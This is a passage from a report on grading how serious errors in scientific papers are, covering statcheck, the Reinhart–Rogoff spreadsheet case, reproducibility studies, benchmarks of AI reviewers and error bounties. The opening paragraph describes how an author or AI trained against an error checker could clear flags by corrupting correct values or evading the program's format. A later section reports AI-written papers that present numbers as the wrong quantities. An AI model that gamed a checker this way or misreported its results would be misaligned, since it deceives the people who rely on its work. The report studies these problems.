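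The study also measured errors with the same program that the journals used to remove them, a problem that random assignment would not fix. An author can clear a flag by correcting the mistake, but also by changing a correct p-value to match a misprinted t, or by rewriting the result in a format that the program skips, such as one of the small departures from APA style that Böschen lists. All three would show up as a decline in inconsistencies. Anyone who trains a critic or an AI author against this check faces the same problem.

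### Whether inconsistencies are a sign of deeper trouble

An inconsistency that changes no claim might still be worth reporting if it pointed to a badly run study. The best-known evidence for this is a 2011 paper by Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, which examined 49 psychology papers whose data had earlier been requested for reanalysis. Researchers had shared the data for 21 of the papers but not for the other 28. Seven of the 28 papers without shared data contained gross inconsistencies, compared with none of the 21 with shared data (p = .015). Inconsistencies of any kind were also 56% less frequent in the papers with shared data, after adjustment for the number of results and their p-values.

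Claesen and colleagues obtained the original data and reproduced these results, then tried other reasonable ways to analyse them. The link between sharing and inconsistencies was significant in 24 of 32 analyses. The whole sample had only ten gross inconsistencies. For these, the link held when they counted papers with at least one, but mostly disappeared when they counted individual errors.

In the three studies in their 2017 paper, Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues tested related predictions on far more papers. They expected fewer errors in journals with a data-sharing policy and in papers with public data.

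| Comparison | Inconsistency rate with public data or a badge | Rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Two journals on decision making | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| PLOS and *Frontiers in Psychology* | 13.7% | 12.9% |
| *Psychological Science*, papers with and without an open-practice badge | 11.8% | 9.7% |

All three differences were in the opposite direction from the prediction, though none was statistically significant. The evidence on policies supported the prediction only slightly more. After PLOS began to require public data, its inconsistency rate rose from 12.5% to 13.5%, while the rate at *Frontiers* rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. The difference between these increases was significant and in the predicted direction, but the other two studies gave no consistent support, and none of the three found an effect on gross inconsistencies. Gross inconsistencies are so rare that even these samples could have missed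 a moderate effect.

These studies looked at data posted because a journal asked for it, whereas the 2011 test looked at data requested by a stranger who wanted to reanalyse it. An author with something to hide has more reason to refuse the stranger. Claesen and colleagues therefore ran a closer replication, with 286 papers from 2012 whose authors had received such a request. Gross inconsistencies appeared in 14 of the 178 papers without shared data (7.9%) and seven of the 108 with it (6.5%), a difference that chance easily explains (p = .82). For inconsistencies of any kind, sharing was associated with a 17% reduction that was not significant, and only seven of 96 alternative analyses found a significant link.

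The larger samples leave little support for the 2011 result. Inconsistencies could still be informative, because refusing to share data is only a rough sign of a badly run study. Authors also refuse to protect privacy or because they lack time. A more direct test would be to reanalyse the raw data behind papers with and without inconsistencies and compare how often the findings fail to hold up.

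## Why a flipped significance verdict is not the same as a changed claim

A gross inconsistency flips the verdict of a significance test, but the paper's claims don't always have to change as a result. Correcting an error can also ruin a claim without flipping any verdict.

| | Every claim stands | A claim changes or loses much of its support |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | p = .28 misprinted as .028 beside a sentence reporting no difference; a failed check on a treatment that nobody doubts; .049 corrected to .051 | The walking paper's recall result, .01 corrected to .10 |
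| Verdict stays | The walking paper's age result, .715 corrected to .751 | "p < .001" corrected to .04 under a headline claim; a reversed sign; a wrong standard deviation that a meta-analysis picks up |

### Flips that change no claim

Suppose the walking paper also reports that the two groups had slept equally well, t(28) = 1.10, p = .028. That t gives p = .28, so statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency. But the t and the sentence are both right, and the only error is an extra zero typed in the p-value. The 23 probable typing mistakes that Etemady and Roettger found in linguistics were of this kind.

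A flip can also affect a result that the paper's claims don't depend on. Experimenters often run a manipulation check, a test of whether the treatment did what they intended. If the walking paper reports that walkers had faster heartbeats, t(28) = 1.98, p = .04, the correct p-value is .058 and the check has failed. That gives little reason to doubt that the walkers walked. If the treatment had been a sad film, though, the same flip in the mood ratings would be serious, because those ratings would be the only evidence that the film made anyone sad.

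The correction from .049 to .051 is harder to grade. Suppose the walkers recalled 4.07 more words than the sitters, with t(28) = 2.06 and p = .049, and the authors then find a one per cent mistake in the standard error. The corrected result is t(28) = 2.04, p = .051. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 0.02 to 8.11 words and now runs from −0.02 to 8.15. If the abstract states that walking "significantly" improved recall, that word is now false. If it states only that walking improves recall, the evidence for that claim is about as weak as it was before.

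### Changed claims without a flip

Now suppose the recall result reads t(28) = 2.15, p < .001, and the p-value is a misprint for .04. Both values are below .05, so the inconsistency counts as minor, but the headline claim has lost most of its support. If walking had no effect, chance would produce a p-value below .001 in one experiment in a thousand, and a p-value of .04 or lower in one in 25.

A reversed sign does more damage and leaves no inconsistency. If someone mixes up the labels of the two groups, the paper reports that walkers remembered more when they actually remembered less. A two-sided p-value is the same for t = 2.50 and t = −2.50, so the recomputed value matches the printed one and the program passes the result.

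Other errors do their harm in a later paper. Meta-analysts often convert results to an effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In the original walking paper, that is 3.4 / 5.5 = 0.62. But if a table lists the standard error of each group's average (1.4) in the column for standard deviations, a meta-analyst will calculate 3.4 / 1.4 = 2.4, nearly four times the correct value. The walking paper's own t is still 1.70. By the definitions used so far, the mistake is a slip in the walking paper but may be a material error in the meta-analysis, so its grade depends on which paper's claims we count.

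### The objection that the line is arbitrary

One could object that a flip measures nothing, because .05 is only a convention. A flip is indeed a poor measure of how much the evidence has changed. Moving p from .049 to .051 takes a drop in t of 0.02, while moving it from .001 to .04 takes a drop of about 1.5, yet only the smaller change counts as a gross inconsistency.

But crossing the significance threshold has effects, because people act on it. Nuijten and Polanin observe that researchers in health and social science still draw conclusions from significance tests alone, and that policy decisions can follow. They cite a review in which the average social-science meta-analysis contained nearly 60 such tests. Economists mark significant coefficients with stars. A star that the coefficient and its standard error don't support might invalidate an article's conclusions and mislead its readers,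 according to *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024). Journals also favour significant results, so an author whose p-value had come out at .051 might have written a different abstract, or no paper at all.

The reply is convincing as a prediction of what authors and readers will do. It doesn't justify grading errors by whether they flip a significance verdict, since people act only on the results they care about, and nobody acts on a heart-rate check. A flip is a good reason to read whatever the authors based on the result.

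### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

The best-known dispute over whether an error mattered, which involved no significance verdict, was about *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper compared economic growth at different levels of public debt in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. Reinhart and Rogoff sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of debt to GDP. Within each group, they averaged each country's growth, then averaged those country averages. Average growth was 4.1% where debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both middle groups, and −0.1% where debt was above 90%.

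The paper became a standard argument for cutting public spending after the financial crisis. Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the averages. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed the student was wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon's team their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that a formula in the spreadsheet that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

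They also objected to two choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they had given every country equal weight, however many years it spent in a group. With 1946–49 left out, New Zealand had a single high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 years. The published average came from seven countries (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US, in that order):

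(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 = −0.1.

The −7.9 is New Zealand's −7.6, miscopied from another sheet. The table below applies the corrections one after another, using the recalculated averages from Herndon and colleagues.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Copying error corrected | 0.0% |
| Formula corrected as well | 0.3% |
| Omitted years restored as well | 1.9% |
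| Every year of every country weighted equally | 2.2% |

The widely reported formula error accounts for 0.3 of the 2.3 points. Of the five countries the formula dropped, only Belgium contributes to that 0.3. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90%, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already chosen to leave out all the high-debt years of Australia and Canada. The World Economic Forum's guide nevertheless attributed the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error".

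Whichever of the other two steps comes first adds 1.6 points, and the second adds 0.3. In the table, restoring the years comes before changing the weights. New Zealand's bad year dominates the average only when the country's other years are missing and the country also gets a seventh of the weight, so fixing either problem removes most of the distortion.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error at once. Their statement, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, called it a "regrettable slip" that did not significantly affect their central message. In May they published a formal correction, *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013). Fixing the formula gave an average of 0.3%. Also restoring missing years for New Zealand gave 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical growth series they used. One series has a boom in 1950 and a slump in 1951, and the other has a boom of about 14% to 16% in 1951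 and a slump in 1952.

They also pointed to the medians, which a single extreme country can't drag down. Median growth with debt above 90% was 1.6% in the original paper and 1.9% with the formula fixed, compared with 2.9% in the group just below. That fits the paper's central finding that median growth is about one per cent lower at high debt. Using one of the two New Zealand series raises the 1.9% to 2.5%, narrowing the gap to only 0.4 points.

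The critics still concluded that high debt does not consistently reduce growth. In their figures, average growth was 2.2% above the 90% line and 3.2% just below it, with no sudden drop. A commentary from the think tank CEPR (2013) added that the remaining gap was far from statistically significant.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The claim about medians survives the formula correction. But the 2010 paper also said that average growth was "several percent lower" above 90%, and neither side's final figures support that. The critics' gap is 1.0 point, and the gap in the correction is 1.5 or 0.4 points. Fixing the formula alone would have left a gap of 2.2 points, so the famous error comes close to being a slip. The claim about averages failed because of the missing New Zealand years together with the equal weights.

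Many readers had taken away a third claim, that growth collapses once debt passes 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff had warned against this reading in August 2010. They compared their threshold to a 55 mph speed limit, because the risk of a crash doesn't jump from unlikely at 54 mph to near certain at 56. Ryan's plan nevertheless presented the threshold as "conclusive empirical evidence". Grading the errors by their effect on the budget debate would therefore mean grading them against a claim that Reinhart and Rogoff had disowned.

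Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) reports that the critics' paper also needed a correction. A table note listing the countries that the spreadsheet formula had dropped left out Belgium, the one whose exclusion had changed the result. The correction didn't change any calculations, so the error was a slip.

### Whether conclusions survive recalculation

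To find out how often errors change claims, researchers have to redo published analyses and then judge the conclusions, because a famous case can't show how common the problem is. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, recalculated one prominent finding in each of 35 articles from the journal *Cognition*. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, did the same for 25 articles in *Psychological Science*. Artner and colleagues (2021), in *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research*, tried to reproduce the key claims of 46 articles from unpublished data that their authors supplied. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, checked effect sizes that meta-analysts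 had taken from earlier studies.

| Sample | Checked | Not reproduced | Effect on verdicts and conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 articles in *Cognition* | 1,324 values | 64 (5%) | No verdict flipped; no conclusion clearly affected, three articles undecided |
| 25 articles in *Psychological Science* | 789 values | 37 (5%) | Three verdicts flipped; no conclusion appeared affected, three articles not fully checked |
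| 46 articles in three APA journals | 232 key claims | 69 (30%) | 13 of 185 significant claims (7%) lost significance |
| 33 meta-analyses | 500 effect sizes | 224 (45%) | No average effect gained or lost significance |

The two Hardwicke studies counted a value as wrong if it was still off by 10% or more after the original authors had a chance to help. Before that help, 40 of the 60 articles had at least one such value, mostly because the authors described their analyses unclearly. The three flips in *Psychological Science* are real examples of the top left cell of the two-by-two table. Two turned a non-significant result into a significant one, one did the reverse, and no conclusion appeared to depend on them.

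Across both studies, the teams could fully judge 54 articles, and none had a conclusion that was clearly overturned. With a sample of that size, the true rate of overturned conclusions could still be about 5%. It may well be higher in ordinary papers, since these authors had posted usable data and the teams picked simple analyses.

Both teams also acknowledge that judging whether a conclusion survived is partly subjective. They considered the size and number of the errors, any flips in significance, and how precise the hypothesis was. In one *Cognition* article, the effect size fell from 0.65 to 0.23, and the team judged the conclusion safe because the smaller effect still fitted the hypothesis. A meta-analyst who copied the 0.65 would have overstated the effect almost threefold. A hypothesis that predicts only the direction of an effect can still hold after large errors are corrected, so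 the vaguer a paper's claims, the fewer of its errors will count as material.

Artner and colleagues found more problems, perhaps because they looked only at key claims. In their reanalysis, 7% of significant claims lost significance, more than four times the 1.56% of significant results that statcheck flagged in the eight-journal count. Part of the difference is expected, because redoing an analysis from raw data exposes mistakes that leave the printed numbers consistent with each other. But the 7% counts every changed verdict, including any claim whose p-value moved from just below .05 to just above it.

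Many effect sizes in the meta-analyses were wrong, but correcting them changed the overall results little. Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce 224 of the 500 effect sizes they checked, in 150 cases because the reports were too incomplete or ambiguous to follow. Recalculation gave a noticeably different value for 114 of the 500, and 31 of those differences were large. The differences changed the average effect, its confidence interval or the estimated variation between studies in 13 of the 33 meta-analyses, mostly by a small amount.

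Averaging explains much of this. In a meta-analysis of 20 equally weighted studies, a single wrong effect size moves the average by a twentieth of the error. If one of the 20 is the walking paper, entered as 2.4 instead of 0.62, the average rises by 0.09. (Maassen and colleagues found two effect sizes with this same confusion of standard error and standard deviation.) Errors in opposite directions also cancel, and the errors Maassen and colleagues found were almost evenly split, with 162 recalculated values larger than reported and 165 smaller.

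The largest shifts could still matter to a reader who wants to know how big an effect is. In one meta-analysis, correcting three of the 11 sampled effects cut the average from 0.35 to 0.23. Neither figure was significant, so a rule that counts only flipped verdicts would ignore the loss of a third of the effect. In two others, correction changed the result of the test for variation between studies, which became significant in one and stopped being significant in the other. The errors may also do more damage than these results suggest, because the team kept the reported number when information was missing and chose the closest match when the description was ambiguous.

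### Real numbers in the wrong place

Papers written by AI agents contain a kind of error that neither statcheck nor GRIM is designed to catch. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's organisers released every file the agents produced, so a reader can look up where a number came from.

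The team hand-checked 211 reported results from a sample of these papers and found 53 without proper support. Only six of these were missing from the agent's files; the other 47 were in the files but were reported as the wrong quantity. After adjustment for how the team sampled the results, such misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported results. In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the new method belonged to the baseline it was meant to improve on. In another, the 1.57 presented as a multiplier for the amount of computation was the time in seconds that one step had taken. Elsewhere, a standard deviation was reported as an average error, and the result of a single run as the average of three.

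The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the printed number. This check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results, since nearly all of them were in the files. It also accepted 88% of the numbers the team had deliberately made wrong, because large result files contain so many values that almost any number will match one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a check that uses context. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the printed number, then counts the words that the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It repeats this with up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the printed number only if its overlap is large enough and higher than that of every altered value. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file listed 0.87487 under "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected an encoder result of 0.1000,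 which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting.

Of the 85 results it certified, 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it certified only about a third of the supported results, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, accepted nearly all the supported results, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

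These errors can be as damaging as a reversed sign. If the baseline's score is printed as the new method's, the paper may have no evidence that the method works, even though all its numbers agree with each other. The team recorded where each number came from but not what the paper concluded from it, so it is unknown how many of the 47 were that serious. The results for one agent suggest that many may be slips. The benchmark's AI judge, which examined only a few headline numbers per paper, rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as the second-best agent, yet the context check certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this agent reports its headline numbers correctly but is careless with the rest.

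## Tracing an error to the claims that depend on it

To find out which of a paper's claims depend on a wrong number, someone could correct the number and redo the calculations that use it. It takes less work to map the paper's argument and measure how far the error is from a main claim, which can serve as a substitute. Researchers who need examples of serious errors can insert them into papers, or collect papers that their authors later corrected or withdrew.

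### Correcting the number and recomputing

In correct-and-recompute, the checker works out what a suspect number should have been, finds every result that depends on it, and recalculates those results in order. The checker then rereads the sentences that cite them and lists which claims still hold and which don't.

Here is another invented example. A second team repeats the walking experiment with 80 students, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Their abstract states that walking improves recall and that the time of day makes no difference. They report t(78) = 2.24, p = .028 for recall, and a table gives the average number of words remembered:

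| | Morning (20 students) | Afternoon (20 students) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 23.5 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Sitters | 21.8 | 22.2 | 22.0 |

The two sessions are the same size, so the walkers' overall average should be 24.0, halfway between 23.5 and 24.5. It is listed as 25.0, so at least one of the three entries is wrong.

Suppose it is the 25.0. The difference between walkers and sitters then falls from 3.0 words to 2.0. If the standard deviation is 6.0 in every group, the standard error of the difference is

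6.0 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 1.34,

so t falls from 2.24 to 2.0 / 1.34 = 1.49, and p rises from .028 to .14. The first claim in the abstract has lost its only significant result, and the error is material.

Now suppose that the 23.5 is a misprint for 25.5. The overall average of 25.0 is then right, and the main test doesn't change. The benefit of walking in the morning rises from 1.7 words to 3.7, compared with 2.3 in the afternoon. The difference of 1.4 words between the sessions has a standard error of 2.68, so t is only 0.52 and the claim about the time of day stands as well. The error is therefore a slip, as it would be if the 24.5 were a misprint for 26.5.

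The printed t of 2.24 agrees with the 25.0, which is some reason to suspect one of the session averages. But the authors may have calculated t from a wrong average. The students' individual scores would show which entry is wrong. Without them, the checker can only report that the grade depends on which one it is.

Missing data is the usual obstacle to recomputing, and even with the data, the two Hardwicke teams often needed the original authors' help. Recomputing is also no help in grading a missing control group, because there is nothing to recalculate. Both teams acknowledged that the final step still takes judgement.

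Finding everything that depends on a number is easier if the authors have recorded what each claim depends on. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, comes with a machine-readable list of its claims. Each entry points to the figures, stored numbers and code that support the claim, and to the other claims it depends on, so a reader can look up which claims depend on a given result.

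Many AI graders predict the result of the recalculation instead of doing it. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, the judge model calls a borderline flaw critical if fixing it could plausibly change the main conclusions. Ryu and colleagues give a model the paper, its main claims with their evidence, and one claim that a review point seems to threaten, then ask how severe the threat is. Prediction works for flaws of any kind, but the grade depends on how accurate the model's guess is.

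### Distance in a claim graph

A claim graph is a diagram of an argument, with a node for each statement and a link wherever one statement supports another. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) use such graphs to grade errors in the Contradiction Benchmark, Sakana AI's test for AI reviewers. They first altered sentences at random, but some alterations changed a claim in the abstract and others a minor detail of the set-up, and they didn't want to count both equally.

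They took 257 papers from five machine-learning conferences and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, draw a graph of each. The nodes have five types:

| Node type | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Claim | An assertion, graded main, secondary or tertiary |
| Evidence | A result or observation, graded high, medium or low |
| Methodology | A new technique or approach |
| Implementation | Details of how the authors ran the experiments |
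| Mathematical theory | A new theorem that the paper proves |

A main claim has distance 0. Every other node's distance is the number of links on the shortest path to any main claim, and errors at greater distances are supposed to be less serious. For each paper, the team picked one node at random at each distance, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph the node came from to contradict the original point. Each contradiction went into its own copy of the paper, which gave 1,164 test cases.

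Sakana's review system goes over a paper three times before writing a review. The table shows how often a judge model found that at least one of four such reviews caught the contradiction. The comparison system is simpler, uses the same underlying Claude model, and writes one review.

| Distance from a main claim | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's system, four reviews | 73.4% | 47.2% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 21.5% | 15.2% | 38.9% |
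| Simpler system, one review | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 0% |

Detection by Sakana's system falls steadily with distance, except for a jump at distance 6 that is based on only 18 papers, and Teo and colleagues conclude that their severity scale is well calibrated.

That conclusion assumes that serious errors are easier to find than minor ones, which often isn't true. Swapped group labels are serious but leave no inconsistency, while a misprinted age comparison is harmless and easy to catch. The experiment also offers other explanations for the fall:

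- Authors usually state a main claim several times, in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. A contradiction in one place clashes with the others. If a paper gives a setting only once, a changed value may clash with nothing. In one of the benchmark's distance-3 examples, GPT-4.1 changed several settings, including a number of steps from 2 to 5.
- The instructions for drawing the graph require implementation details to link to evidence, never directly to a claim. They are therefore always at least two links from a main claim, so distance is partly a measure of what kind of statement the error is in.
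- Sakana's system read only the main text, up to ten pages, so it would have missed any contradiction in an appendix.
- Its instructions tell the reviewer to concentrate on major issues that are critical to the main contributions, and to pick out a few points for the final review. It may have noticed some distant contradictions and left them out.

The last of these partly supports Teo and colleagues, because leaving out distant errors as unimportant is consistent with their scale. But the detection rates don't distinguish errors the reviewer noticed but left out from errors it never noticed. A better test would show people each altered passage and ask which main claims would fail if the passage were true. The team had people rate 50 of the contradictions, but only on whether they read naturally.

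Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much an error matters, because an error far from the main claim can undermine it as completely as a near one. Distance works for the original walking paper, where the recall test supports the main claim directly (distance 1) and the age comparison supports it through the assumption that the groups were alike (distance 2). It fails for one of the benchmark's own examples, a paper that trains a system using a learned radar simulator. The simulator has to be differentiable, meaning that the training algorithm can work out how small changes to the input affect the output. The contradiction is a statement that the simulator is neither differentiable nor faster than the physics-based one it replaces. If that were true, the training method wouldn't work, yet the contradiction has distance 5.

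Other measures could use the same graph. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) distinguishes the longest chain of prerequisites behind a result from the full set of them. A better way to grade severity might be to delete the faulty node and count the main claims left without adequate support. That requires a fairly complete graph. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes claim graphs as an aid to reviewing, but says that no such graph is exhaustive or can replace the written argument.

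### Errors built to break a claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a claim and inventing an error. The models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed the main claims of 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, then rewrote one or more passages to introduce a subtle conceptual mistake that would undermine a given claim.

One of the papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's submissions. It claims that in one dataset, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of their targets undetected. In the original, a reviewer's score for a paper is half the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work, and a bid doubles it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid used to raise the score from 0.26 to 0.52 and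 now raises it only to 0.36. With bids this weak, the 30% figure no longer looks plausible.

Xi and colleagues tested in two ways whether the claim really failed. First, a fresh copy of the model that wrote each error checked that it was a genuine new mistake, and not an announcement of an error or a limitation the paper already had. This filter rejected only 66 of about 13,000 errors. People then examined 59 errors from each model and accepted 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%) as valid scientific errors.

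Neither check reran anything, and nobody simulated the weaker bids to see how many papers the colluders would get. A valid scientific error also doesn't always invalidate a claim, so the 90% and 97% are upper limits on how often the claim failed.

The 30% came from a simulation that used the right formula. The obvious correction is to restore that formula, which leaves every claim in the paper standing, so the planted error is a slip by this report's definition. It could have been a material error if the authors had really run their simulation with the wrong formula. A reader of the altered paper can't tell which of these happened and should certainly raise the problem. This difficulty also applies to the Contradiction Benchmark, whose label means that the paper as printed no longer supports its claim. The claim might still hold once the error is corrected.

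Xi and colleagues then discarded errors that were too easy, including any error that the model which wrote it could find again in the altered paper. They kept one error per paper for each of the two models, which left 713 paper-error pairs. Only 19 of these are errors in reported results, and the instructions had ruled out numerical typos, so the benchmark is of little use for studying misprinted p-values.

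In the test, a model has to quote up to ten passages that contain the most serious errors. GPT-5 found the planted error 39.1% of the time with ten guesses, 19.2% with three and 9.0% with one. The other four models found it between 19.8% and 35.2% of the time with ten. These scores are from 2025, and newer models would probably do much better, judging by their progress on real errors.

The scoring compares only the quoted passages, so a model can earn credit for quoting the right passage for the wrong reason. For example, the accepted passages for the collusion paper include the sentences that state the 30% result, so a model that quotes this headline claim as an error would get credit for finding the faulty formula.

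FLAWS also includes only errors that are meant to be fatal, so it can test whether a critic finds damaging errors but not whether the critic can tell them from harmless ones. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, at least asks people directly whether each flaw is consequential as well as real.

### The correction record

Using real errors avoids the doubts about planted ones. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They grade the 59 errors that led to an erratum, or published correction, as milder and the 32 that led to a retraction as more serious.

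The benchmark includes very few reported errors. The team started with PubPeer comments and authors' notes on papers they had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. About 27,000 of these pointed to a specific place in a paper. Only 273 remained after the team dropped papers from before 2024 and errors that a reader couldn't detect from the paper alone. The team then required an admission from the authors and checked by hand, which left 83 papers with 91 errors. Only four of those errors concern statistical reporting, compared with 37 in equations or proofs and 27 duplicated images.

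The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one on the list. Newer systems find a much larger share, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which splits a paper into segments and checks each one at length, found 89.7%. The grader was more lenient than SPOT's, so part of the improvement over 2025 comes from the scoring.

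WithdrarXiv-Check is larger. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, began with 6,018 arXiv papers whose authors appeared to have withdrawn them because of critical errors. Only 2,190 had withdrawal notes that seemed to specify the error, and many of the other notes were as vague as "some mistakes". After further checks, 1,225 papers remained, about half of them in mathematics. The checks excluded papers whose errors were in code or unreliable raw data, because a reader can't find those errors in the manuscript. They may be some of the most damaging errors in experimental fields.

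Zhang and Abernethy tested whether o3 could find the stated error in each of 245 papers, with five guesses per paper. Its score depended heavily on the judge. It was 48.2% when two judge models had to agree on a match, but would have been 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge. Vague withdrawal notes make matching harder. One note that Teo and colleagues describe mentions only "a flaw in Lemma 9". Their system's review included a concern about the algorithm in that lemma, but the judge didn't count it as an exact match.

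Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, explains that a correction is for minor flaws, while a retraction is for misconduct or for flaws that invalidate the findings. These notices are therefore a good measure of severity in principle, but an error enters the record only if someone notices it, the authors or the journal accept it, and the journal then acts.

Oppenlaender's analysis of 46,087 retractions shows that retraction practices vary widely among publishers. Elsevier has retracted about four of every 10,000 papers it published, and Hindawi 320. The typical delay before retraction ranges from weeks at some publishers to years at others. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer-science publisher, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident. A fatal error in one of its papers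 is therefore unlikely to lead to a retraction.

Delays in finding or admitting errors also affect which ones a benchmark contains. SPOT appeared in May 2025 and uses only papers published since the start of 2024, so the papers' authors had all admitted their errors within about a year and a half of publication. The benchmark leaves out errors that take longer to find or that authors dispute.

The form of a correction can also mislead. Reinhart and Rogoff published an erratum, which SPOT's rule would grade as milder, but their claim about average growth did not hold after the full set of corrections. A journal may retract a plagiarised paper whose claims are all true. A paper with no correction may be sound, or nobody may have checked it, so the record can supply examples of serious errors but no reliable examples of slips.

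### Cost, objectivity and coverage

| Method | Cost | Objectivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and recompute | High, often including help from the authors | High for the new numbers; whether a claim survives can still take judgement | Numerical errors, where the paper supplies data or enough statistics |
| Distance in a claim graph | Low, since a model draws the graph | The distance rule is exact, but the graph is a model's reading, and no one has shown that distance tracks damage | Almost any error in any paper |
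| Errors built to break a claim | Moderate; only 5% of GPT-5's errors survived the filters and compiled | The location of the error is certain; the failure of the claim is a judgement | Planted errors only, few of them numerical, and no slips |
| Correction record | Low for the grade itself, high for the sorting by hand | The authors admit the error; the grade depends partly on the journal | Errors that someone found and the authors acknowledged |

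A trainer can grade an error that a critic has just found in a new paper only by recomputing the results or using the claim graph. FLAWS and the correction record supply errors that are already graded, which critics can practise on. A trainer who needs thousands of grades can't recompute them all, but could recompute a sample of errors at each distance from the main claims in the graph and count how many claims no longer hold. If errors four steps away overturn main claims as often as errors one step away, the graph is no use for setting rewards.

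## Scales and prices people have set for errors

Several schemes already pay people to find errors, and most pay more for worse ones. Their organizers have to decide in advance what makes an error worse, then defend each grade to a finder who would earn more from a higher one.

### One researcher's price list

The psychologist Ruben Arslan set aside €2,500 of fellowship money for anyone who finds mistakes in Arslan's own work. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, offers these prices:

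| Error | Price |
|---|---|
| Typo | A beer, up to three |
| Missing citation | A beer, up to three |
| Analysis that won't run without some fixing | €10 |
| Coding error that alters a number in the supplement | €10 |
| Result that isn't robust, for example to adding a reasonable covariate | €20 |
| Coding error that alters a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that gives a different conclusion | €100 |
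| Coding error that alters a conclusion | €200 |
| Coding error that alters the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

The reward for finding a slip in the paper itself is an eighth of the reward for finding the worst material error. Rewards are higher for errors in preprints than for errors in published papers, because preprint errors are easier to correct.

Arslan pays once for each type of error, however many times it occurs. In the philosophy article where statcheck flagged all 15 chi-squared tests, a single habit may have caused every error. If so, the finder would receive €50 for all 15. Paying €50 for each wrong number would come to €750, nearly twice the reward for finding an error that overturns the paper's main conclusion.

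One person can claim for at most five items, so a reader who finds a dozen errors earns the most by sending the five worst. Arslan gives the maximum per person as €760, but the five highest-paying rows add up to €770, so the €760 looks like a slip.

Some rewards are low because it is hard to settle whether there was an error. Arslan concedes that a missing citation can be a serious failing, but people can argue for a long time about whether a citation was needed, and a reward of a beer gives them little to argue over. Similar reasoning may explain why pointing out a better statistical method earns half as much as finding a coding error with the same effect on a conclusion. Lower rewards for such complaints also make sense when a reward model scores an AI critic, because the reward model has no firm way to check them.

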